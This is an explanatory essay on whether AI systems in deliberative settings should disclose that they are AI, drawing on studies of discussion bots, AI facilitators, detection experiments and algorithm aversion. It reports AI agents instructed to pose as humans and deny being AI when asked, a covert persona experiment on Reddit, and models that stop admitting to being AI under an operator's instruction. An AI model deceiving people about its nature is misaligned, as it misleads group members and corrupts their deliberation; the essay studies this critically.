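# Should AI systems that influence group deliberation disclose or conceal that they are AI?

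## Group deliberation and the roles AI takes in it

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons to form a judgement or reach a decision together. Governments, civic groups and online communities use it to work through public questions, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to contribute arguments, manage the discussion or draft the group's joint statements. Whether these systems should disclose that they are AI is an open question.

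*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reproduces a sample chat from October 2024 in which a small group discusses whether health care should use AI. Hubbard likes the idea because AI could speed up data analysis. Morales sees risks, Rhoades adds that AI is biased, and Hubbard replies that better data would fix the bias. A program called "Alex" then posts a message asking whether the group has considered reliability, since AI works without human limitations. Alex uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find an argument that nobody has raised. In some of the groups that the researchers set up, the label on the message included the letters "AI". In others, it read only "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)" and did not tell members that Alex was a machine. This raises the questions of whether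 those members should have been told and whether knowing would have changed what they did with the argument.

### What deliberation is meant to deliver

*Deliberation and Development* (2015), a book on collective action in unequal societies, defines deliberation in intentionally minimal terms as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. It treats deliberation, voting and bargaining as the three ways a democracy makes decisions. Voting counts people's existing preferences and bargaining trades them off, while deliberation can change them, because people may hear reasons they had not thought of. The Scottish Government's *D is for deliberation* (2024) includes "giving (and taking) public reasons" and re-examining one's preferences among the hallmarks of deliberation, along with seeking evidence and comparing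 alternatives.

People want group deliberation to give reasons a hearing, and they also want participants to have equal standing. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's ideal of an association that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". The philosopher Jürgen Habermas included a similar condition in what he called the ideal speech situation, in which all participants have an equal opportunity to speak and be heard (Sharoff, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026).

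Deliberation should also end in a result that members can accept as theirs. The Scottish Government holds that deliberation can make a decision more legitimate, especially one that involves trade-offs, because people have worked together to find a conclusion acceptable to all. Unanimity is not always the aim, though. In Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, organisers do not ask members to agree. They survey members before and after the discussion, and the result is the shift in individual opinions.

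Alex's remark about reliability may serve the first of these aims whether a person or an AI wrote it. Equal standing is harder to apply to a speaker that is not a citizen and will not live under the policy. People who accept a conclusion as their group's own also have some idea of who was in the group.

### Three settings

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot to reflect the wider population. The members hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and usually write recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, has recorded more than 800 assemblies and similar processes held since 1971, according to its study *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). One of them met in Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024 to discuss youth homelessness. The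 organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30, who met for two weekends and then issued 23 recommendations. When an assembly meets in person like this, the members can see each other and the facilitators, and they know roughly why each person is there.

Some assemblies meet by video, where it is less obvious who is present. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, built for Deliberative Polling, puts 8 to 15 people in a virtual room. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how staff can enter that room without the participants seeing them.

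Online forums are open to almost anyone with an account. People write when it suits them, often under a screen name, and most readers never meet the writers. Newspaper comment pages are forums in this sense, and so is Decide Madrid, where city residents post proposals and comment on them. Some people only read, and moderators or filters remove spam and abuse. Forum operators had to compromise on whether users should identify themselves long before LLMs. Gelauff and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Friess and Eilders, who concluded that requiring people to identify themselves improves rationality and civility but may reduce participation and inclusion.

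A consensus tool involves almost no conversation. On Polis, the best-known example, organisers post short "seed" statements, participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each one, and anyone may add a statement for others to vote on. The software treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places people with similar rows close together, sorts them into opinion groups, and shows which statements divide the groups and which win support across them. Participants see one another only through their statements and as dots on a map of opinion. More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation of this kind in 2024, and about 6,000 used Polis to comment on draft recommendations from Austria's climate assembly in 2022.

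*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) draws on Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that existing methods tend to achieve only two of three democratic goals: political equality, wide inclusion and thoughtful discussion. Mass votes are equal and inclusive but not thoughtful. Forums can be inclusive and thoughtful, but organised interests may dominate them. Assemblies treat members equally and give them time to think, but can seat very few people. The need for skilled facilitators is part of the constraint. The OECD reports that a facilitated group works best with between 6 and 12 people, so 6,000 participants would need at least 500 groups. Much of the interest in AI comes from the hope that it could ease this limit.

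### Four roles

An AI participant contributes opinions or arguments on the same footing as the human members. It receives the conversation so far and whatever its operators have given it, and produces messages that everyone in the group reads. For Alex, the researchers compiled a list of arguments by surveying 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe. Two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute chat, the model compares the conversation with the list, and the program posts a random one of the arguments not yet raised. The chat window shows members the argument and the name Alex, but not the list or the rule for choosing from it.

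A variant of this role is the delegate, an AI that receives one person's views and speaks for that person to others. *Habermolt* (2026), which concerns such delegates, observes that most systems still require participants to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how much deliberation can happen. The OECD expects that citizens may one day own such agents, but describes the present use of agents in participation as very limited.

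An AI facilitator guides the discussion, for example by prompting people, sharing out turns or raising missing arguments. Alex counts as one in the groups where the label said "Moderator", although the program did exactly what it did elsewhere. The Stanford platform is a fuller case, with over 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025. It takes in the participants' speech, live transcripts, a record of who has spoken and the time left on the agenda. What it puts out reaches different audiences:

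- Everyone in the room sees the speaking queue, a countdown (45 seconds a turn by default) and the current arguments for and against. After 20 seconds of silence everyone also gets a prompt to speak.
- A member who has been quiet for some time, typically three minutes, gets a private prompt. Some of these prompts contain the argument that the group has discussed least.
- Supervisors receive a warning when the software detects possible abuse, together with the result of a quick poll of the members not involved.

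Human facilitators of Deliberative Polls must not express opinions or add outside information. The platform keeps to the spirit of this rule when it privately prompts a quiet member, because it draws only on arguments that people vetted beforehand and that members can look up on the agenda. Yet if the quiet member takes up the suggestion, the others hear a person make an argument that software selected, and they have no particular reason to suspect that software was involved.

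Accounts differ on whether a facilitator of this sort is a distinct character. Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, write that it has no moderator persona, so that groups take charge of their own conversation. The OECD, describing a Chilean deliberation on the same platform in 2021, says that "the AI facilitator Alice" distributed speaking time. A participant in Chile could have honestly said either that an AI was running the meeting or that nobody was.

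An AI mediator turns members' separate views into a proposed common statement. The main example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that takes each member's written opinion and drafts a statement for the whole group to judge. Tessler and colleagues distinguish this from managing live discussion, which they leave to human moderators or other software, but the OECD classifies the system as facilitation. The distinction is worth keeping because a facilitator affects who speaks and about what, while a mediator supplies words that members may adopt as their own. Polis maps where people agree but leaves the drafting to someone else, so it is not a mediator in this sense.

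The private assistant serves one human member. It answers that person's questions or improves the wording of their drafts, and only they see its replies. The rest of the group reads whatever the member decides to send. Sharoff argues for such help because official language is hard to read. In a test on documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, between 92 and 96 per cent of sentences needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. An assistant can also help members make themselves understood, by recasting a personal story as the structured argument that institutions expect. That may bring in people whom the others would otherwise ignore. It also makes authorship a matter of degree, because a contribution can express a person's sincere view in words they would never have chosen.

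### What is in use now

The OECD study, a collaboration with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the broadest recent overview of practice. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries and groups them into nine uses.

| Use | What the AI does | A case from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Groups and summarises large volumes of comments | Cambridge, UK: staff estimated that it halved analysis time in a 2024 planning consultation |
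| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about how to take part | Bogotá's chatbot Chatico |
| Translation | Lets people read and write in their own language | Conference on the Future of Europe, in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text, or text into speech | Belgium's 2023 citizen panel on AI |
| Information development | Drafts and adapts explanatory material | Swindon's easy-read versions of council documents |
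| Moderation | Detects spam, hate speech and fake campaigns | The Slovak president's social media accounts |
| Facilitation | Guides live discussion and looks for common ground | Chile's 2021 deliberation, with 514 people |
| Simulation | Pictures the effects of a policy option | Helsinki's redesign of three streets |
| Participation architecture | Structures a whole platform for dialogue | Finland's national consultation on Polis |

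Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief that condenses the study, counts 15 of the 50 cases as sense-making, 9 as virtual assistance and 8 as translation. None of the other six uses has more than 4 cases. Most public bodies in the sample therefore use AI to process what people have written or to help them find their way around, often where no participant would notice it. AI rarely guides a live discussion, and acting as a participant is not among the nine uses.

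These numbers describe examples found through desk research. The chapter that presents them, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, warns that the findings therefore do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Desk research also finds only projects that somebody has written about, so the table would not include an AI that joined a forum under a human name if its operator never disclosed it.

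### Reading the experiments

Evidence about how an AI label affects a group comes largely from experiments. In these, random assignment means that chance decides who gets which version, so apart from luck the versions differ only in what the researchers changed. Vuk and colleagues assigned whole chat groups, since everyone in a chat has to see the same Alex. Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. A standardised effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. In the second Alex experiment, groups without the bot voiced an average of 15.4 distinct arguments, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so an effect of 0.2 would be a difference of 0.6 arguments per group.

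A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well; if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of these intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval includes zero, researchers call the result non-significant, but this does not show that there is no effect. If the interval for the effect of an AI label runs from −0.25 to 0.15 standard deviations, the data fit no effect, but they also fit a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is negligible. They state beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, and conclude that the label makes no practical difference only if the whole interval (by convention a 90 per cent one) falls inside those bounds. Small experiments seldom meet this standard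 because their intervals are too wide.

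## When silence about being an AI amounts to concealment

Alex had "AI" beside its name in some groups but not in others. Someone who puts an AI into a discussion has more options than these two, ranging from inventing a human life for it to fully explaining its purpose.

| Degree of disclosure | What the group sees | What members may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented human persona | "Marta", who mentions her night shifts as a nurse | That the speaker is a person and that the shifts happened |
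| Human-sounding name | "Alex", with no other details | That the speaker is a person |
| Silence | "User 4417", with no hint either way | That the speaker is a person, if they assume this of every user |
| General notice | A line in the joining instructions: some members may be AI | Which members are AI |
| Label on each message | "Alex (AI)" | Who runs the AI, and why |
| Label with purpose and sponsor | "Alex (AI), run by the city council to raise arguments the group has missed" | Finer points, such as how the AI picks an argument |

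In a covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, researchers used invented personas, whereas the unlabelled Alex had only a human-sounding name. A general notice that a group includes AI does not tell people which members are AI. A label on each message does, and so provides identity disclosure, which means telling people that a speaker or author is an AI. Adding the AI's purpose and sponsor partly provides intent disclosure, which means telling people what an AI has been instructed to achieve, and how. A label that appears only on an account's profile page will reach few of the people who read its messages.

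### Anonymity, concealment and impersonation

In an anonymous discussion nobody's identity appears, and everyone knows this. A reader who cannot tell whether "User 4417" is a teacher or a landlord lacks information but has not made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* illustrates the difference by contrasting a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia with one who wrongly believes it is Riga. Concealment means leaving people to believe that an AI is human, so they hold a false belief, like the person who thinks the capital is Riga. Impersonation goes further by giving the AI a false human identity. This is like wearing a police uniform without being a police officer, which the encyclopedia lists among the ways to deceive without making a statement.

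The encyclopedia's list also includes remaining silent, but philosophers disagree about when silence qualifies. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". The operator of a silent AI could reply that they caused no false belief, because the members assumed on their own that the AI was human. Chisholm and Feehan, whom the encyclopedia discusses, would reject this excuse. They count letting a false belief continue as deception "by omission", as when an adult does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. Carson holds the narrower view that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who keeps quiet about an exemption that would save her client money.

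In *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James Edwin Mahon objects that the client's expectation does not by itself show that the adviser intended to mislead anyone. This affects how much to blame an operator. It matters less to group members, who are equally mistaken whether the operator left out the label on purpose or never thought of it. Concealment, as defined here, includes both cases.

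US contract law has drawn a similar distinction. Clark, in *Fraud Is A False Representation Continued*, from a contracts handbook, quotes the Supreme Court's remark that "mere silence is quite different from concealment". He limits concealment to facts that only one party knows and that this party ought in good faith to disclose. An AI's operator is often the only party who knows that it is an AI.

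Silence misleads a group when its members assume every speaker is human and cannot tell otherwise. Whether they assume this depends on the setting. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social platform on which AI agents write all the posts and comments. An AI that does not disclose what it is there misleads nobody who knows the site. By contrast, the *Guidelines* of Hacker News, a technology forum, state that it "is for conversation between humans", which gives users an explicit reason to assume that a person wrote each comment. Members of a citizens' assembly have an even stronger reason to assume the others are human, because the organisers chose the participants by lot from the population.

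### Four hard cases

A bot that posts among pseudonymous users without saying it is an AI conceals what it is, unless the forum has warned them that bots take part. Its operator might object that everyone on the forum hides who they are, but a screen name only withholds which person is writing. Readers still assume that the writer is a person who holds the opinion and may have to live with the policy under discussion. After a clear general notice, the case for calling the bot's silence concealment is weaker, because a reader who takes a particular account for a person knows that this might be wrong.

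When a human member pastes an AI's text into a discussion, readers know who posted it but may be mistaken about who wrote it. The forum LessWrong allows posts to quote AI output that falls below its usual quality standards, provided that the writer labels it as a quotation, says which model produced it and how, and adds something substantive. Without such a label, whether the member's silence amounts to concealment depends largely on what they have done with the text. A member who has read it, agrees with it and will answer questions about it has adopted the argument, much as people adopt arguments from newspapers. A member who passes on an AI's replies unread is concealing an AI participant, because others think they are reasoning with the account's owner.

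A non-native speaker who uses AI to polish a comment supplies the opinion and the reasons, and takes only the wording from the AI. This practice is common in science. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) finds the shift in vocabulary strongest among non-native writers of English and attributes much of it to help with grammar and style that journals already permit. On this account, researchers keep quiet to avoid a stigma rather than to hide misconduct. Labelling a polished comment "AI" would also mislead, since readers would take a person's view for a machine's. A note that AI helped with the wording would be accurate. Hacker News nevertheless bars AI-edited comments as well as AI-generated ones, so a user who polishes a comment there breaks a rule even though nobody has mistaken a machine for a person.

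An AI delegate that speaks for a named person, as in the Habermolt system, can mislead others even when it uses that person's real name with permission. Suppose a delegate posts as "Anna Keller" with Anna's consent. The opinions may be hers, but she is not reading the replies, and a member who makes a personal appeal to her believes that she is. Her consent does not correct that belief, but naming the account "Anna Keller's AI delegate" would. Accuracy is a separate problem. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI that imitates particular people, notes that most earlier work judged imitations by how closely a model's survey answers or choices in games matched the person's. A close match on a survey would not show that Anna would have made the same concession as her delegate in a live discussion.

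### An experiment on detection

These judgements assume that members cannot recognise an AI for themselves. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested this with 786 adults recruited online. Participants worked by text chat in groups of three that included zero, one or two AIs. Each group spent ten minutes on one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by their survival value after a winter plane crash, deciding whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or inventing a film plot. Everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Stuart. The researchers told participants that they would work with other participants, and did not mention AI until the end of the study.

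Supportive AI agents praised suggestions and built agreement, while contrarian agents doubted and dismissed suggestions. Both kinds had instructions to write at most 20 words at a time in casual language, make occasional spelling mistakes and refer to everyday human experiences. About every 25 seconds, the program checked the chat and had a 50% chance of posting, so the agents' messages came at irregular intervals. If anyone asked whether they were AI, the agents were to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". The experiment therefore tested impersonation more than mere silence about being an AI.

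Afterwards each participant said whether each of the two teammates was human or AI, or answered "not sure". This gave 1,572 judgements.

| Teammate | Answer "AI" | Answer "human" | Answer "not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants identified 31.7 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, which is the hit rate. They also said "AI" about 27.6 per cent of the humans, which is the false alarm rate. Neither figure measures skill alone, because a person who answered "AI" every time would score 100 per cent on both. Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that every teammate seems machine-like to some degree, that these impressions form one bell curve for humans and another for AIs, and that a judge says "AI" above some threshold. The sensitivity score, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves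 in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For a hit rate of 0.317 it is −0.476, and for a false alarm rate of 0.276 it is −0.595. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.119, or about 0.12. Yan and colleagues, who did not round the rates first, report 0.117. Leaving out the "not sure" answers also gives about 0.12.

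A score of zero means a judge cannot tell AI teammates from human ones. At 0.12, a judge who favoured neither answer would be right 52 per cent of the time if half the teammates were AI, compared with 84 per cent at a score of 2. The 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.007 to 0.257, includes zero, and even its upper end corresponds to only 55 per cent correct, so good detection is very unlikely under these conditions. In the groups with two humans and one AI, where participants could compare a human and an AI directly, the scores were 0.017 for contrarian agents and −0.068 for supportive ones. Yan and colleagues found no reliable advantage for any age group or level of education, or for people who knew more about AI.

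Participants noticed how their teammates behaved but drew the wrong conclusions from it. They rated the supportive agents as much more supportive than the contrarian ones, and they rated AI teammates as slightly less human overall than real people (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale). When participants explained why they thought a teammate was AI, including when they were wrong, they tended to mention speed, repetition, scripted-sounding replies and disagreement. They were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly and wrote less conversationally, but the actual AIs wrote more conversationally than the humans and, across the whole sample, replied more slowly. The AIs also used a wider vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of".

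A statistical classifier could use these differences to identify the AI. Yan and colleagues trained one on the chat logs and tested it on groups outside the training data. In 149 groups with two humans and one AI, it picked out the AI 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Removing timing information made no difference. The chats therefore held enough evidence to identify the AI, but participants failed to use it. Still, the classifier had an easier task than a forum moderator would, because it was trained on labelled examples of agents with the same two sets of instructions and only had to pick the one AI among three participants.

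*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an earlier study of undisclosed AI teammates, reports the same false alarm rate, 27.6 per cent, and nearly the same share of "not sure" answers. The two papers may well share data, so the earlier study adds less than it might seem to.

### Silence without a persona

People may find it easier to recognise an AI that has no instructions to seem human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had interrogators question a person and an AI and decide which was human. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73 per cent of its games. Without that prompt, the models did about as well as people among participants recruited online, but worse among undergraduates. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting to pass as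 human.

Interrogators in such a test also know that one of the two is a machine. *Who are you?* describes a much larger game whose players were warned too. Over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and they guessed correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and 60 per cent of games against a bot. They did better than the participants in Yan and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a warning helps somewhat, though the game and the experiment differed in other ways as well.

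Chakraborty and colleagues studied a setting closer to a forum. They placed 221 students in nine discussion threads that ran for four days. Three threads had only human members, three included generic AI agents and three included AI agents with personas. The generic agents said little about themselves, using words such as "I" or "my" in 7 per cent of their contributions, against 94 per cent for the persona agents. When asked whether anyone in their discussion was an AI, 66 per cent of students said yes in the threads with generic agents, 64 per cent in those with personas and 61 per cent in those with no AI. With about 70 questionnaires for each type of thread, chance could easily produce gaps of this size. Most students suspected an AI, and their suspicion had little to do with whether one was there.

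### Why suspicion falls mostly on humans

The consequences for a forum depend on how many of its members are AI. Suppose that a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are AI, and that people judge them at the rates Yan and colleagues found. They will say "AI" about 32 of the 100 AIs and about 248 of the 900 humans. Of the 280 members under suspicion, only 32, or about 11 per cent, are AI:

(0.10 × 0.317) ÷ (0.10 × 0.317 + 0.90 × 0.276) ≈ 0.11

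Before anyone made a judgement, each member had a 10 per cent chance of being an AI. An accusation raises that chance to about 11 per cent and a verdict of "human" lowers it to about 9 per cent, so neither is very informative. Real forum users do not judge every member, so they would make fewer than 280 accusations. The share of accused members who are AI would still be about 11 per cent, as long as users remained only slightly more likely to suspect an AI than a person.

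Even much better detection software would wrongly flag many people. If it caught 95 per cent of the AIs and flagged only 5 per cent of the humans, it would flag 95 AIs and 45 people on the same forum, so about a third of those flagged would be human.

Existing detection software is often far less accurate than this. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English and on professionally edited versions of them. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from none to all of the human-written texts, and the same edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an earlier test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers.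 The detectors flagged fewer of the essays after ChatGPT improved the wording, so a writer who used no AI was more likely to be accused of using it than one who did.

Autistic writers report similar trouble. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor whose emails drew a false accusation and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had made her teacher suspicious. These individual accounts do not show how common the problem is.

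Being suspected of using AI can harm a writer. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, asked US adults to assess press releases attributed to fictional freelancers. Participants put their likelihood of hiring the writer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they did not suspect AI, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected it. Part of this link may run the other way, because a reader who dislikes a text may blame AI for it. Participants suspected men more often than women (42.2 against 35.3 per cent) and writers with East Asian names and photographs more often than white Americans (42.0 against 35.1 per cent). The difference by nationality was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style, and they found no significant difference between Black and white writers. A group that discounts a member's argument because it wrongly suspects AI also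 treats that member unfairly, although the study concerned hiring rather than deliberation.

A general notice could make this worse. Members would know to expect AI but not which messages come from it, and they are poor at working that out. A label on each AI's messages lets them stop guessing, if they trust the forum to label every AI.

### Whether users can look after themselves

Knowing about AI may not be enough to protect people from an undisclosed one, though an operator who prefers silence might argue that it is. There is some evidence that people can learn to protect themselves. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game in which they voted on which player was the AI, and their odds of voting correctly were about 50% higher at the start of the second day than on the first. Some of their messages drew on information that the AI did not have. But the pupils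 knew they were looking for an AI, whereas strangers on a forum may not know that one is present and share few private facts with which to test one another.

Users can also ask whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in the UK and found that 62.6 per cent had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out which it was. Only 31 per cent of the replies asked directly, and 37 per cent contained no explicit test. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. A member of a citizens' assembly might hesitate to ask a fellow citizen for the same reason.

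Asking directly doesn't guarantee a true answer either. The researchers gave 17 text models roles such as customer service agent or companion, without telling them what to say about being AI. The models admitted to being AI in 8 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When instructed "Never say you are AI", even the models that had disclosed most often did so in only 3 to 27 per cent of cases. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed in nearly 90 per cent of cases with no role or instructions, but in below 5 per cent under this instruction. The operator writes those instructions, so the reliability of the answer depends on the same party that chose to stay silent. An honest person would also reply "no, I'm human", so the member who asked learns little from that answer.

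## How people treat a participant they believe to be an AI

Members of a group may believe that a participant is an AI because it is labeled as one, because it says so when asked, or because they guess. They may then treat it differently from a person who makes the same contributions. Psychologists studied this reaction long before chatbots could join a discussion, mostly by giving people forecasts or advice from a machine. Some experiments found algorithm aversion, the tendency to give advice or contributions less weight because they come from a machine. Others found algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give them more weight for the same reason.

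### The experiments behind the two terms

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants acted as admissions officers for a business school. Their task was to forecast how well past applicants had gone on to do, using the same information as a statistical model. First, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how they had done, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

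People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in this task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in another task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them saw it do better. The result was the same when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

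Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human mistakes. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people with no experience of it and 2.5 among those who had seen its results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this with a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a satnav after one bad suggestion.

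Algorithm aversion in this original sense is a reaction to seeing a machine err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the original work who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than the human forecasts, and that later papers wrongly cite that work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Some read that the estimate was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took the average.

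The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 to 153 pounds after receiving advice of 163 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

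Algorithm appreciation, the tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person, weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who make forecasts regularly, which made their forecasts less accurate. Both exceptions matter for deliberation because participants often arrive with their own views and some know the subject well.

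### When each reaction occurs

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, which statistically combined 163 studies with more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 settings. People preferred AI to a human when they thought AI was more capable at the task and did not think the task called for personal treatment. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they wanted someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

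This explanation fits both sets of experiments reasonably well, since seeing a model err makes it seem less capable, and guessing a stranger's weight calls for little personal treatment. Its weakness is that, according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each setting for AI's capability and the need for personal treatment, and the coders may have seen the tasks differently from the participants.

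Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average they found mild aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it varied with how the experimenters labelled the AI and what it was for. They also argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it, so an average over twenty years may be a poor guide to how people react now.

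Deliberation includes both kinds of task. Grouping 3,000 comments by theme resembles sorting a dataset, while listening to a member describe an eviction is personal. If Qin and colleagues' explanation is right, the same assembly might welcome an AI that groups comments but resent one that listens to members' personal accounts.

Believing that a speaker in a group is an AI can affect how willing people are to join, how much they trust the speaker, how much weight they give its arguments and how much say they allow it in the outcome. The belief may affect some of these and not others. For example, a person might turn down an invitation because an AI will run the meeting, even though they would have found its arguments persuasive.

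### Willingness to join

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, examined the decision people make before a discussion starts. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. The survey covered twelve tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and selecting a balanced set of participants. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, three carried out by AI and three by humans. The survey randomly assigned which tasks each person saw and who carried them out, and the descriptions were otherwise nearly always identical.

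After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they were in taking part. They also answered five questions about the quality they expected, including whether the process would be fair and whether people like them would find it hard to be heard.

| Measure | Humans carry out the task | AI carries out the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part (above the midpoint) | 47.4% | 40.0% |
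| Expects good quality (above the midpoint) | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. On the full scales, it was about 0.3 points for both interest and expected quality, or 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively. These effects are small but could matter to an organiser. If attendance fell in the same proportion as interest, a process that would have attracted 100 volunteers would attract about 84.

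The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and smaller among those who saw more benefits, used AI more often or tended to attribute human qualities to it, such as a sense of humour or a personality. For interest in taking part, the penalty of 0.30 points rises to about 0.43 for someone who rates the risks of AI one point above average, and falls to about 0.20 for someone who sees AI as one point more humanlike than average. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference.

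Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that AI facilitation could create a new "deliberative divide". Assemblies already struggle to attract people with little interest in politics, and an AI facilitator could also put off people who distrust AI, whatever their education or income. This would be a particular problem for an assembly on AI policy, which might lose many of the sceptics whose views it needs. Organisers could partly correct for this by selecting members for their attitudes to AI as well as for age and education, if enough sceptics volunteered.

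At the end of the survey, the researchers asked the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one of the AI versions why. Of these, 45 per cent cited distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the answers into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

This survey measured people's stated interest in taking part, without having them meet an AI or attend a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider this a strength, because experiments that pay people to deliberate with an AI miss those who would have stayed away. But stated interest may not predict attendance. Each respondent also read about both AI and human facilitators, which may have made the difference matter more to them than it would in a single invitation. The survey described an AI that organised or facilitated the discussion, so the result may not apply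 to an AI participant that argues alongside the members.

### Trust and the sense of being heard

People who do join want the others to listen to them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested whether an AI can make people feel heard. Participants received a reply from either an AI or a person, and the researchers told them, not always truthfully, which of the two it came from. This design separates the effect of the reply from the effect of the label.

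People felt more heard when an AI wrote the reply than when a person did, but less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. According to USC's (2024) announcement of the research, the two effects were similar in size, so honestly labeled AI and human replies did about equally well. The human writers had no training in emotional support, so a skilled human facilitator might have done better. The AI label had less of a negative effect on people who felt more positive about AI.

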